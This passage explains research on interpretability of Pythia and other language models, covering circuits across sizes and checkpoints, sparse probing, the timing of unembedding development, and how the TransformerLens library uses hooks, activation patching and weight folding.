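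Open weights have also shown that induction heads work in different ways. Olsson and colleagues saw signs in GPT-2 of a variant that uses the position vectors in the residual stream. An earlier head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and copies its position, and the induction head then attends to the next position. Pythia shouldn't be able to use this variant because it has rotary embeddings and no position vectors in its residual stream.

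### The same tasks at six sizes

Tigges and colleagues asked whether a circuit found in a small, fully trained model also describes larger models and earlier stages of training. They used four tasks from earlier research, each with an altered prompt that reverses or weakens the expected answer.

| Task | Prompt | Expected answer | Change in the altered prompt | Score | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
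| Indirect object identification | "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" | "Mary" over "John" | "Mary gave" replaces "John gave" | Logit difference | 70 |
| Gendered pronoun | "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" | "he" over "she" | A name of the other gender | Logit difference | 70 |
| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | Any number above 32 | The first year ends in 01 | Probability of valid years minus invalid ones | 200 |
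| Subject–verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | "are" over "is" | "key" replaces "keys" | Probability of agreeing verbs minus the others | 200 |

Finding a circuit by activation patching takes at least one forward pass for every connection in the model, which is too slow for hundreds of checkpoints. They used a faster method called edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. An edge is a connection from the output of one component, $u$, to the input of a later one, $v$. The method estimates what corrupting that edge would do to the loss $L$:

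$$\text{score}(u \to v) \approx (a_u^{\text{altered}} - a_u^{\text{original}}) \cdot \nabla_v L$$

Here $a_u$ is the output of $u$ on each prompt, and $\nabla_v L$ measures how sensitive the loss is to the input of $v$. Integrated gradients averages that gradient over several points between the two prompts, which makes the estimate more accurate. They then searched for the smallest set of high-scoring edges, up to 5% of the model's edges, that kept at least 80% of the model's performance while every other edge carried activations from the altered prompt.

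Tigges and colleagues searched for circuits in the checkpoints of all Pythia sizes from 70M to 2.8B. To save computation, they measured only task performance for the 6.9B and 12B models. A circuit that keeps 80% of the model's performance may still lack parts that the model uses. Wang and colleagues' test for missing parts takes too much computation to repeat at this scale, and Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee their circuits are complete.

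All the Pythia models except the 70M reached about the same scores. Beyond a certain size, extra parameters did not make a model learn a task sooner. On the name task, the 410M to 2.8B models learned fastest, while the 6.9B and 12B learned about as slowly as the 160M. The largest models train with the smallest learning rates, which may partly explain why they learned more slowly.

To find the heads behind these abilities, they then scored induction heads, the name movers from GPT-2 small, successor heads (which turn "Thursday" into "Friday") and copy suppression heads (which lower the logit of words that have already appeared). At every size, name movers appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, as the model improved on the name task or just before. Copy suppression heads formed in the same period but at different speeds. These heads work against the right answer in GPT-2 small but help in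 Pythia, because there they lower the logit of the repeated name.

"At similar points across scales" is a loose description. The range from 2 to 8 billion tokens contains only three or four Pythia checkpoints, so one model could form a head twice as early as another and still fit. The shared timing may also come from things the models have in common, such as the data order and the point at which the learning rate peaks. Tigges and colleagues suggest instead that models learn the most frequently useful skills first, and that all Pythia models train on the same mix of text.

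For the name task they also checked whether models of different sizes use the same method. In the finished 160M model, name movers and copy suppression heads write the answer. The name movers depend on S-inhibition heads, which steer attention away from the repeated name, and the S-inhibition heads depend on induction heads. For each link, they ablated the heads and divided the effect by that of ablating every component that could feed the same step. The ratios were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that write the answer. They stayed high in every model from 160M to 2.8B and through the rest of training once the circuit had formed. However, the larger models also use duplicate-token heads, which detect repeated words and are absent from the 160M circuit.

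Larger models also had larger circuits. The correlation between model size and the average number of components in the circuit was 0.9 for greater-than, 0.72 for the name task and for agreement, and 0.6 for pronouns. With six sizes, a correlation of 0.72 or higher would arise by chance about one time in ten, so only the greater-than result is convincing on its own. Larger models also have far more components that a circuit could include. The 70M model has 48 heads and 6 MLPs, while the 2.8B model has 1,024 heads and 32 MLPs.

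The results support using small models, which need much less compute, to study simple tasks. They are much weaker evidence about hard tasks. The four tasks are easy enough for a 160M model, so there may be few ways to solve them, and Tigges and colleagues expect that harder tasks could behave differently. They also studied only Pythia models, so they cannot tell how much of the consistency comes from the models' shared recipe.

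### Heads that change jobs

The heads that carry out the method change during training even though the method itself stays stable. In Pythia 160M, head 6 of layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped acting as one at 30 billion. The main successor head, head 9 of layer 5, lost that role near the end of training, just as head 0 of layer 11 took it up. The model's scores stayed level throughout. Earlier studies of this kind trained models on at most 50 million tokens, and the heads in those models appeared to keep their roles once they had formed.

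Tigges and colleagues measured how much circuits changed during training. They compared each checkpoint's circuit with earlier ones, dividing the number of components the two circuits shared by the number that appeared in either. Circuits were generally more stable in larger models, but the pronoun circuit still changed considerably late in training. A finding about one head may therefore hold only for one checkpoint, even if the description of how the model does the task remains correct.

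Rivière and Trott found similar changes in how Pythia handles ambiguous words. For 504 pairs of sentences, they measured the distance between a word's vectors in the two contexts, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They then calculated how much of the variation in human ratings of relatedness this distance explains. It explained 15% for the 14M model, 52% for the 410M and 60% for the 6.9B, which did best and came close to the 64% that represents agreement among people. Performance changed sharply around steps 1,000 and 2,000, and by step 2,000 the 14M model had almost reached its final score.

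In the 14M model, two heads in layer 3 began attending from "lamb" to the word before it as performance improved. Attention patterns alone can mislead, so the researchers varied the sentences. With "friendly sort of lamb", head 1 still attended to "friendly", but head 2 mostly attended to the preceding word, "of", regardless of what it contributed. When the clue was a verb or another noun, different heads attended to it. The 410M model had several heads that attended to the clue in all of these cases.

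They then disabled heads by setting their query and key matrices to zero, and compared the drop in performance with the drop from disabling control heads in the same layer. In the 14M model, disabling head 1 hurt performance earlier in training and disabling head 2 hurt it later, a change they call "passing the baton". The drop from disabling the chosen heads was larger than the drop from disabling the control heads by about 21% of the original score. This gap was under 1% in the 410M model, and the layer with the best representation showed no difference.

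The heads that look most like general-purpose disambiguation heads therefore matter least individually. This is probably because the 410M model has 384 heads, 16 times as many as the 14M model, so other heads can compensate when one is disabled. The evidence that these heads perform disambiguation in the 410M model is weak until someone disables larger groups of them.

### Sparse probing

Attention heads are convenient to study because each one produces a visible attention pattern. Neurons in the MLPs have no such pattern, so Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, used probes to ask how many neurons a model needs to represent a property of the text. An ordinary linear probe reads every neuron in a layer. A $k$-sparse probe reads only a chosen set $S$ of $k$ neurons:

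$$P(\text{property present}) = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_{j \in S} w_j a_j\Big), \qquad |S| = k$$

where $a_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$, and training sets the weights $w_j$ and the constant $b$. If a probe with $k = 1$ can tell French text from other text nearly as well as a probe that reads the whole layer, a single neuron carries most of that information. If accuracy keeps rising as $k$ grows, the information is spread over many neurons.

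They trained probes on every layer of seven Pythia models, from 70M to 6.9B, and scored them on text held out from training. The properties came from ten collections:

- the language of European Parliament documents
- the programming language of source files
- which part of the Pile a document came from
- parts of speech
- grammatical relations between words
- word forms such as verb tense
- plain features of the text such as capital letters
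- particular compound words
- LaTeX features in scientific papers
- facts about people, such as occupation

On average, larger models represented these properties with fewer neurons, but the trend varied by property. Some properties gained a dedicated neuron only in larger models, some split into narrower properties with their own neurons, and others changed little or showed no clear pattern. So a researcher who finds a neuron for a property in a small model can't assume it has a single counterpart in a large one.

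The trend is partly due to larger models having more neurons to search. Each Pythia MLP has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so the 70M model has about 12,000 neurons and the 6.9B model has about 524,000. A search for the best single neuron therefore has over 40 times as many candidates in the larger model. Testing on held-out text protects against neurons that fit the training examples by luck, but the larger pool is still more likely to contain one that happens to track the property well. As with other probes, the model may not use the information that a sparse probe finds.

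### The order in which skills appear

The probing and circuit studies both used only Pythia models. Liu and colleagues compared the order in which ten models from several suites learned tasks. They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "running" or naming a country's capital, and chained these into 38 composite tasks, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They counted a task as learned at the first checkpoint where the model's accuracy passed a fixed threshold, which was 80% in the main comparison.

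The rank correlation between the orders in which two models learned the tasks averaged 0.81 over the 45 pairs of models and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. All the models learned copying first, along with picking out who a pronoun refers to. Changes of case and word form came next, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge, and last the harder and composite tasks.

Models of similar size sometimes correlated more strongly than models with the same training recipe. OLMo 2 1B had a correlation of 0.92 with Pythia 1.4B, which a different group trained on different data, but only 0.72 with OLMo 2 13B. The scoring may explain part of this, because tasks that a model never learned all tie for last place in its ranking. Two small models that fail the same hard tasks will therefore look alike.

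The agreement also depends on the definition of learning. When Liu and colleagues counted a task as learned once a model reached some fraction of its own best score, the correlations dropped substantially. They prefer the fixed threshold because a weak model can reach most of its own best score and still be bad at the task. That is reasonable, but it means the shared order describes when models become competent at tasks, not when they start to improve.

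In 54 of 76 cases, the composite task appeared no earlier than either of its parts. This is close to a logical requirement, since a model that can't form "running" can hardly produce "RUNNING". In 19 cases the composite appeared before one of its parts, and in three cases, all involving the task of giving a word's first letter, it appeared before both. These exceptions suggest that a model need not divide up a task the way a researcher does.

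The study connects the order to what happens inside the models, though it doesn't identify any circuits. For each task, the researchers averaged activations over prompts that the model answered correctly to get a "function vector". They then predicted the learning curve of a composite task from the curves of tasks with similar vectors. The average $R^2$ per model was between 0.68 and 0.84. This $R^2$ is a squared correlation, so it can be high when a prediction has the right shape but the wrong height, and most learning curves rise. The average error is more informative. It was between 7 and 20 percentage points of accuracy, and it grew by a further 13.5 points on average when the prediction could use only simple tasks.

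### Why a rising logit is ambiguous

Most of these studies decide when a model has learned something by looking at its output. He and colleagues argue that this can give the wrong date, because the output depends on the unembedding, which the model is also still learning. Let $h$ be the final residual-stream vector after normalisation and $w_v$ the row of the unembedding for token $v$. The logit is their product, $\ell_v = h \cdot w_v$. At a later checkpoint the state has become $h + d$ and the row $w_v + e$, where $d$ and $e$ are the changes since then, so the logit is

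$$(h + d)\cdot(w_v + e) = h\cdot w_v + d\cdot w_v + h\cdot e + d\cdot e$$

Subtracting the old logit leaves the change:

$$d\cdot w_v + h\cdot e + d\cdot e$$

The change in a logit between two checkpoints is the sum of three terms, which are the change in the state read through the old unembedding row, the change in the row applied to the old state, and the product of the two changes. In a made-up one-dimensional example, the state grows from 1 to 3 and the row from 0.1 to 0.5, so the logit rises from 0.1 to 1.5, a change of 1.4. The change in the state alone accounts for 0.2 of this, the change in the row alone for 0.4, and the product of the two changes for the remaining 0.8. Someone who measured only the logit could not tell this from a case where only the state had changed. Comparing checkpoints with the logit lens has the same problem, because the lens uses each checkpoint's own unembedding.

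An unembedding swap separates the two. The researcher keeps the state from checkpoint $t$ and reads it with the unembedding from checkpoint $s$:

$$\ell^{(t,s)} = h^{(t)}\big(W_U^{(s)}\big)^\top$$

After "The keys to the cabinet", Pythia 1B's state at step 1,000 favours "is" when read with the unembedding from that step and "are" when read with the one from the end of training. Only the unembedding has changed, so the difference must come from it.

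The probe instead predicts whether the subject is singular or plural directly from the state, without the unembedding. If the probe succeeds and the model's output is wrong, the state contains information that the model can't yet use in its output. He and colleagues also trained probes on the untrained model's states, on the prompt's tokens alone and on random numbers, to check that the probe wasn't finding the answer by some shortcut.

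In Pythia 6.9B, the probe was almost perfect on simple agreement prompts by step 512, while the model's own choices were still at chance. The model therefore encodes the subject's number before its output reflects it. None of the unembeddings from the other intermediate checkpoints did better than chance on the same states. If no intermediate unembedding can read the information, the unembedding's late development cannot fully explain the delay, and the state must also change.

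The clearest evidence that the unembedding lags comes from ordinary text. Reading Pythia 1B's states from step 256 with the unembedding from step 1,000 lowered the loss by 1.50 nats on Wikipedia pages in nine languages. For states from step 512, the loss fell by 0.15 nats. An intermediate unembedding from another checkpoint gave a lower loss than the original in every language, even after the researchers rotated it to match the original as closely as possible. This rotation removes differences due only to a change of coordinates.

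The agreement example failed that check. The final unembedding raised accuracy on Pythia 1B's states at step 1,000 from 80% to 92.5%, but accuracy fell to 56.6% after rotation. The result on ordinary text is therefore more reliable than the "keys" example.

### When the unembedding changes

To find when the unembedding itself develops, He and colleagues fitted one dictionary of directions to its rows at 32 checkpoints at once. Each direction keeps its identity through training, so researchers can track how it grows, rotates or fades. They combined six measures of change, such as how far the directions rotate between checkpoints, and looked for the period when several peaked together. For comparison, they shifted each measure in time independently.

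This gave the Pythia window already mentioned, steps 512 to 1,600, or 0.4% to 1.1% of the way through training. The peak was stronger than chance at all three sizes, though least clearly in the largest (p = 0.04, compared with 0.005 for the others). Simpler measures that don't use the dictionary put the largest movement slightly earlier, ending at step 256 or 512, so the edges of the window depend on the method. OLMo 2 7B peaked at 1% to 3% of its first training stage, but that peak did not stand out from the shifted data (p = 0.12).

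The rows also come to reflect words' meanings during this period. In Pythia 160M, the researchers trained probes to tell from a word's row whether the word belongs to a category such as animals. The probes' average accuracy was at chance in the untrained model and 87% at the end of training, and they could recognise all 35 categories by step 1,000.

These measurements show when the unembedding changes, but not whether the speed of that change determines when abilities appear in the output. To test this, the researchers trained the four 31M models already mentioned. Three differ only in the unembedding's learning rate. The fourth keeps the standard rate but halves the initial period in which the rate rises. The table compares each run's loss with the standard run's at 0.27 billion tokens, early in training. The "gap" is the difference between what a probe can read from the state and what the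 model's output shows, on a test of how common the next word is.

| Unembedding learning rate | Typical direction peaks at step | Gap closes by step | Early loss compared with the standard run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 times the standard rate | 128 | 2,048 | 0.88 nats higher |
| Standard | 64 | 1,024 | – |
| 4 times the standard rate | 32 | 1,024 | 1.20 nats lower |

A faster unembedding developed earlier and made the early model look much better, but the final losses differed by at most 0.06 nats. Halving the warm-up did not move the peak. In the slowest run, applying the unembedding from step 512 to the states from step 256 gave a loss 0.91 nats lower than the step-256 unembedding did. In the fastest run, each checkpoint's own unembedding gave the lowest loss. Someone comparing two training recipes after a short trial run could therefore choose the one with the faster unembedding and gain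 nothing by the end of training.

This experiment is the best evidence that the unembedding's speed matters. But the unembedding holds about 42% of the parameters in these small models, compared with about 10% in Pythia 1B, so its influence may be smaller in larger models.

### Which dates are in doubt

He and colleagues suggest that the timing reported for induction heads may partly reflect the unembedding, because that timing falls at roughly 1% to 2% of training in large models. The unembedding's window in Pythia runs from about 1.1 to 3.4 billion tokens, which overlaps the start of the 2.5 to 5 billion tokens reported for induction heads.

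The estimate of when the heads form seems reliable, because the score for finding them uses attention patterns, which don't involve the unembedding. The unembedding could more easily affect the jump in in-context learning, which is measured as a difference in loss. The experiment with mixed keys is still good evidence that the unembedding isn't the main cause of the jump. It altered only the attention heads, and the jump appeared in one-layer models and came earlier in deeper ones.

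The dates in Tigges and colleagues are more vulnerable because they measured task performance from logits and probabilities, and He and colleagues note that some of the scores for individual heads also pass through the unembedding. Tigges and colleagues suggested that the heads limit how fast even large models can learn a task, but an unembedding that reorganises at the same step in every size would produce a similar limit. Their later findings are not affected because they concern training long after the window ended, when heads in the 160M model changed roles while the method for the name task stayed the same.

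Rivière and Trott's study of ambiguous words avoids the problem because it compared vectors inside the model and did not use the output. The sharp change they found at step 1,000 is some evidence that the internal states themselves change in this period. The order of skills that Liu and colleagues reported is also fairly safe, since their checkpoints are tens of billions of tokens apart and the unembedding has settled before most of them.

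The claim that models learn word endings before meanings is harder to judge, because the two were dated with different measurements. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues used output probabilities to date word endings to before 100 million tokens in Pythia. The unembedding is still very immature then, which could make this date too late, but an earlier date would only strengthen the claim. They dated meaning by when a word's vector begins to resemble its final form, which happened well after 1 billion tokens. A vector can carry a word's meaning long before it stops changing, so the gap between the two dates may come from the measurements. A probe for meaning at the same early checkpoints would be a fairer comparison.

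## Hooks and TransformerLens

Training a probe like that requires the model's activations, which the software running the model normally discards once later layers have used them. Researchers capture them with hooks, functions that run at a chosen point in the forward pass and can read or replace the activation there. TransformerLens is the best-known library for doing this.

### How a hook works

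Most open language models run on PyTorch, a Python library for neural networks. A PyTorch model is a tree of modules. The model contains layers, each layer contains an attention module and an MLP module, and these contain individual matrices. A user can attach a function, called a forward hook, to any module. PyTorch calls the function each time the module finishes and passes it the module, its inputs and its output. If the function returns nothing, the run continues with the original output. If it returns a tensor (an array of numbers), later layers use that tensor instead.

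This code attaches a hook to one MLP in GPT-2 small. PyTorch counts layers from zero.

```python
saved = {}

def read(module, inputs, output):
    saved["mlp"] = output.clone()

def silence(module, inputs, output):
    return torch.zeros_like(output)

mlp = model.transformer.h[4].mlp
handle = mlp.register_forward_hook(read)   # or silence
model(tokens)
handle.remove()
```

`read` leaves the model's predictions unchanged and stores a vector of 768 numbers for each token in `saved`. `silence` stops the MLP from adding anything to the residual stream.

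Many bugs come from omitting `clone` or not running the last line. Without `clone`, `saved` would point to the model's own memory, and a later step that overwrites that memory would change the saved numbers. The last line removes the hook, which otherwise stays on the model. If the script crashes before that line, every later experiment in the same session runs on a model with a silenced MLP, without an error message.

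PyTorch hooks also reach only what enters or leaves a module, and developers choose how to divide their models into modules. Hugging Face's GPT-2 code computes the queries, keys and values of all 12 heads with one matrix, whose output has 2,304 numbers per token. To change the value vector of head 7, a researcher has to know that it occupies positions 1,984 to 2,047. Pythia's code puts each head's query, key and value side by side, so the same edit needs different positions. The attention pattern is even harder to change, because the code computes it in the middle of the attention module.

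### Baukit, Garçon and EasyTransformer

Researchers at first wrote new hooks for each project, and some turned theirs into small tools. David Bau, one of the researchers behind ROME, shared his as *Utilities for instrumenting a pytorch model*. His `Trace` function attaches a hook when a block of code begins and removes it when the block ends, even if the code fails. It can also stop the forward pass after the chosen layer to avoid running the rest. Bau later offered it in a package called baukit, along with tools for computing running statistics such as covariances, which ROME needs for its matrix $C$.

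Anthropic built a more ambitious tool, Garçon, for its own staff. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described it in a note that accompanied *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Garçon gives each model named "probe points". A researcher writes a function in a notebook and attaches it to a probe point, and Garçon runs it on the servers that hold the model. The function can return a replacement tensor or nothing, a convention borrowed from PyTorch. It can also keep results between runs, so a researcher can find the texts that most activate each neuron by running millions of examples and storing only a running top ten. The team used Garçon for essentially all its interpretability work, even on models small enough for a notebook, partly because a server with the model already loaded shortened the wait for the first plot. Anthropic did not release Garçon because the code depended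 on the company's infrastructure.

Neel Nanda had worked on that team. After he left to do independent research, he found good open software for running and training models but very little for examining their internals. He explains in a note in the TransformerLens repository that he wrote the library to fix this and to let people enter the field without working at a company with its own tools. It appeared in 2022 as EasyTransformer, and Wang and colleagues based their code for the name task on that version. Nanda credits Garçon for the core features. In TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, he says his main design goal is to keep the time between having an idea and seeing the result as short as possible.

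### Hook points and the activation cache

TransformerLens gets around the limits of PyTorch's modules by adding "hook points", which are modules that return their input unchanged. Nanda wrote his own transformer code and placed a hook point after each step, including the computation of the queries, keys, values and attention pattern. Because hook points are modules, researchers can attach hooks to them. Each has a name, such as `blocks.0.attn.hook_pattern`. The hook function receives the activation and the hook point, and it may return a replacement activation.

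The `run_with_hooks` command attaches functions for one run and then removes them. In the demo notebook, Nanda uses it to set the value vectors of head 8 in GPT-2 small's layer 0 to zero. This raises the loss on one sentence from 3.999 to 5.453, which cuts the geometric mean probability of the correct next token to about a quarter of what it was. Even `run_with_hooks` can leave a hook behind if a hooked function crashes, so the library has a `reset_hooks` command.

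Another command, `run_with_cache`, attaches a saving function to every hook point and returns the logits together with a dictionary of activations. This is convenient on GPT-2 small, but memory runs out quickly on larger models. Take Pythia 6.9B, which has 32 layers, a stream of 4,096 numbers and 32 heads per layer, and give it one prompt of 2,048 tokens. A 16-bit number takes two bytes, so storing the residual stream once per layer takes

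$$32 \times 2{,}048 \times 4{,}096 \times 2 \text{ bytes} = 0.5 \text{ GiB}$$

An attention pattern has one weight for every pair of tokens, and each head has its own pattern. Storing them all takes

$$32 \times 32 \times 2{,}048 \times 2{,}048 \times 2 \text{ bytes} = 8 \text{ GiB}$$

Attention patterns, and the raw scores the model computes them from, grow with the square of the prompt's length, while the other activations grow linearly. In this model, the patterns take up more space than one copy of the residual stream once the prompt is longer than 128 tokens, and 16 times as much at 2,048. Nearly half of that space is wasted on weights that are always zero, because a head cannot attend to later tokens.

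The table applies the notebook's list of GPT-2 hook points to the same prompt in Pythia 6.9B.

| Activations saved in every layer | Memory for 32 layers |
|---|---|
| Residual stream before and after the layer, attention output, MLP output, and both normalised inputs | 3 GiB |
| Queries, keys, values and head outputs | 2 GiB |
| MLP neurons before and after the activation function | 4 GiB |
| Attention scores before the softmax | 8 GiB |
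| Attention patterns | 8 GiB |

The total is roughly 25 GiB for a single prompt, about twice the size of the model's weights. Researchers therefore pass `run_with_cache` a list of the names of the activations they want, and can make it stop at a given layer.

Researchers can save more memory by doing the calculation inside the hook. To find induction heads, the notebook uses a test like that of Olsson and colleagues, in which a sequence of 50 random tokens is repeated once. An induction head attends 49 places back in this input, so the hook averages each head's attention at that distance and discards the pattern. On Pythia 6.9B, this method would keep 1,024 numbers, one per head, while a full set of patterns would take up gigabytes. In GPT-2 small, head 5 of layer 5 scores extremely high on this test.

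### An activation-patching experiment in code

The notebook also demonstrates activation patching on a version of the name task. The clean prompt begins "After John and Mary went to the store" and ends "Mary gave a bottle of milk to", so the answer is "John". In the altered prompt, "John gave" replaces "Mary gave", so the answer is "Mary". The two prompts must have the same number of tokens so that each position in one corresponds to the same position in the other.

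The measure is the logit of "John" minus the logit of "Mary" at the last token. GPT-2 small scores 4.276 on the clean prompt and −2.738 on the altered one. The code below runs the altered prompt repeatedly, each time restoring the clean residual stream at one layer and one token. `clean` and `altered` are the two prompts, tokenized with `model.to_tokens`.

```python
john = model.to_single_token(" John")
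mary = model.to_single_token(" Mary")

def gap(logits):
    return (logits[0, -1, john] - logits[0, -1, mary]).item()

clean_logits, cache = model.run_with_cache(clean)
high, low = gap(clean_logits), gap(model(altered))

def restore(stream, hook, pos):
    stream[:, pos] = cache[hook.name][:, pos]
    return stream

n_tokens = clean.shape[1]
recovery = torch.zeros(12, n_tokens)
for layer in range(12):
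    for pos in range(n_tokens):
        name = f"blocks.{layer}.hook_resid_pre"
        out = model.run_with_hooks(
            altered, fwd_hooks=[(name, partial(restore, pos=pos))])
        recovery[layer, pos] = (gap(out) - low) / (high - low)
```

The last line computes the recovery score:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{altered}}{\text{clean} - \text{altered}} = \frac{\text{patched} + 2.738}{7.014}$$

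If a patched run had a logit difference of 2.0, its recovery score would be 4.738 / 7.014, or 0.68. A score of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour. Scores can fall outside this range.

The first row of the grid is a useful test of the code. Before layer 0, the two runs differ only at the third name, the one before "gave", so the code has a bug unless restoring that token gives exactly 1 and restoring any other token gives 0.

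In the notebook's results, only the position of the third name matters through the early layers. Heads in layers 7 and 8 then move the information to the final token, where the model uses it to choose the answer. Wang and colleagues found the S-inhibition heads in these same layers. Patching the stream cannot show which heads move the information, but a researcher could find them by running the same loop over the heads' outputs.

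This grid needs 204 patched runs, one for each combination of 12 layers and 17 tokens (including the start marker the library adds). The same grid for a 2,048-token prompt in Pythia 6.9B would need 65,536 runs, so researchers use faster approximations such as edge attribution patching.

### One transformer for every model

Until version 3, TransformerLens had one transformer implementation of its own, called `HookedTransformer`, and converted every supported model into it. A call to `from_pretrained` downloads the published weights and rearranges them into a standard layout. For instance, it splits GPT-2's combined query, key and value matrix into three arrays with a separate slice for each head. Every converted model also has the same hook names.

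A researcher can therefore write one analysis script and run it on many models. For example, the notebook changes "gpt2-small" to "distilgpt2", a compressed version with half the layers, and reruns the induction-head search. The library also loads training checkpoints by number, including those of Stanford's replications of GPT-2 small and medium, with five seeds of each and 600 checkpoints per model, and those of a set of tiny models that Nanda trained. Twelve of his models have one to four layers and come in three kinds, one without MLPs and two with MLPs that use different activation functions. Models of the same depth started from the same random weights and were trained on the data in the same order, so a researcher can compare the effect of the activation function directly.

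Many projects came to depend on the library. In a comment on Manifund, a site where people fund projects, one supporter counted more than 500 public repositories that rely on it, including some from Meta and the evaluation group METR.

### Why weight processing leaves the predictions unchanged

`HookedTransformer` also simplifies the weights as it loads them. The main obstacle to reading a transformer's weights is layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream every time a layer reads it. If $x$ is a stream vector with $n$ entries and mean $\bar{x}$, then

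$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = w \odot \frac{x - \bar{x}}{s} + b, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}$$

Here $w$ and $b$ are learned vectors and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The formula leaves out a tiny constant, epsilon, that prevents division by zero. The derivation in TransformerLens' *further comments* covers these operations one at a time.

**Folding.** The layer that reads the stream multiplies the result by a matrix $W$ and adds a bias $c$. Writing $D_w$ for the diagonal matrix with $w$ on its diagonal, its output is

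$$W\,\mathrm{LN}(x) + c = (W D_w)\,\frac{x - \bar{x}}{s} + (Wb + c)$$

The library stores $WD_w$ as the new matrix and $Wb + c$ as the new bias, so it no longer needs the separate learned vectors $w$ and $b$. Suppose the centred and rescaled stream is $(1, -1)$, with $w = (2, 3)$, $b = (0.5, 0)$, $W = (1, 4)$ and $c = 1$. The original order gives $(2.5, -3)$ after normalisation and then $2.5 - 12 + 1 = -8.5$. The folded matrix is $(2, 12)$ and the folded bias is $1.5$, which give the same output, $2 - 12 + 1.5 = -8.5$.

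**Centring the writing weights.** Every layer subtracts the mean $\bar{x}$ before it uses the stream. The stream is a sum of outputs from earlier components, and the mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so each component can leave out its own mean without changing the result of that subtraction. TransformerLens does this by subtracting the mean from each matrix that writes to the stream. The project's notes describe this as removing one direction that the model never uses, and their writer says they have no idea why removing it would be useful.

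**Centring the unembedding.** The softmax ignores any constant $k$ added to all the logits:

$$\frac{e^{\ell_v + k}}{\sum_u e^{\ell_u + k}} = \frac{e^k\, e^{\ell_v}}{e^k \sum_u e^{\ell_u}} = \frac{e^{\ell_v}}{\sum_u e^{\ell_u}}$$

The library subtracts the average row of the unembedding from every row. This shifts all the logits at a given token by the same amount, so their differences and the probabilities do not change.

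**Folding the value biases.** In GPT-2, each head adds a constant vector $b_V$ to its values. A head's attention weights for a token sum to 1, so the weighted average always contains exactly $b_V$, whatever the head attends to:

$$\sum_j A_{ij}(W_V x_j + b_V) = \sum_j A_{ij} W_V x_j + b_V$$

This part never depends on the text, so the library moves it from the head into the attention layer's bias.

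The only part of LayerNorm that remains is the division by $s$, which is nonlinear and cannot be removed by changing the weights. TransformerLens saves $s$ at its own hook point, so a researcher can hold it fixed and then split a logit into a sum of contributions from individual heads and MLPs. According to the project's notes, holding $s$ fixed is a reasonable approximation for most questions, but it requires care when a circuit makes up a large part of the residual stream, because changing the circuit would also change $s$.

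Folding can also reveal token biases that the original weights hide. GPT-2's unembedding has no bias, but its final LayerNorm does, and folding turns that into a constant for each token in the vocabulary. The constants resemble word frequencies, at about 7 for a comma and for "the" and about −3.8 for the rarest tokens. The constant for "John" is 1.30 higher than for "Mary", which alone makes "John" 3.7 times as likely. This probably explains some of the asymmetry in the patching example, where the model preferred "John" by 4.276 but "Mary" by only 2.738. The recovery score is unaffected because the 1.30 is part of all three logit differences and cancels out.

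### Where the simplifications fail

These steps depend on how a model normalises its stream, and many newer models do it differently. Llama and Mistral use RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square and multiplies by learned weights but never subtracts the mean and has no bias. The learned weights still fold into the next matrix as before. Centring no longer works. Take the stream vector $(3, 1)$:

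| | Original vector $(3, 1)$ | Mean removed first $(1, -1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm, before learned weights | $(1, -1)$ | $(1, -1)$ |
| RMSNorm, before learned weights | $(1.34, 0.45)$ | $(1, -1)$ |

An RMSNorm model can use the mean to carry information, so centring its weights would change its predictions. According to the documentation for the folding function in TransformerLens' `transformer_lens.weight_processing` module, users should turn off the bias and centring steps for these models.

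OLMo 2 normalises each layer's output before adding it to the residual stream, and the layers then read the stream without normalising it. This leaves no LayerNorm to fold into the reading matrix, and nothing subtracts the mean. The loading code, listed in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py*, detects OLMo 2 and skips both folding and centring. It also leaves the unembedding uncentred in models that squash large logits towards a fixed limit, because adding a constant to every logit before the squashing changes the differences between them afterwards.

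The algebra also assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round the folded weights. With 16-bit numbers the rounding is coarse enough that the library recommends loading models without any processing. Mixture-of-experts models are especially sensitive because their layers contain several MLPs, called experts, and pick a few for each token, so a tiny error can change which experts are used. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports that the error in the logits of Mixtral, one such model, had a standard deviation of about 0.002 in 16-bit precision. That is too small to affect most experiments, but it is an average, and the error could be much larger for a token that goes to the wrong expert.

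### The cost of rewriting every model

In the first two versions of TransformerLens, someone had to reimplement each new architecture inside `HookedTransformer` and check the result against the original. Jonah Larson, who became the library's main maintainer in February 2026, calls this the biggest problem with those versions in *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026). He writes that support for new models lagged behind the field and requests for specific models kept piling up. Version 2 supported about 200 models, according to the previous maintainer, Bryce Meyer.

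Any difference between the rewritten model and the original could also make the numbers wrong. A few are known:

- Release notes copied by Safety CLI report that version 2.2.0 greatly improved the accuracy of models "across the board" and urge everyone to update. Activations from earlier 2.x versions may therefore not match later ones.
- The library replaces LayerNorm's epsilon with its own value. This rarely matters, but it breaks a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm. A reader who commented on *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour* posted code that resets epsilon by hand after loading.
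- By default, the library adds a start marker to most prompts, even for models that never trained with one. Heads often use the first position as a resting place when they have nothing to attend to, and without a marker the first real word suffers. A researcher who compares the results with a plain Hugging Face script has to add the marker there too.

None of these errors would stop a script from running, so a researcher would notice them only by comparing the logits with those of the native implementation.

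### Version 3.0

Larson released TransformerLens 3.0 on 17 April 2026. Its new class, `TransformerBridge`, keeps the native implementation and adds hook points to it. Each architecture has an adapter, a file that records which of the native model's modules are the embedding, attention layers, MLPs, and so on. The bridge uses the adapter to give the hook points the same names in every model. Adding an architecture now means writing an adapter, which is much less work than reimplementing the model.

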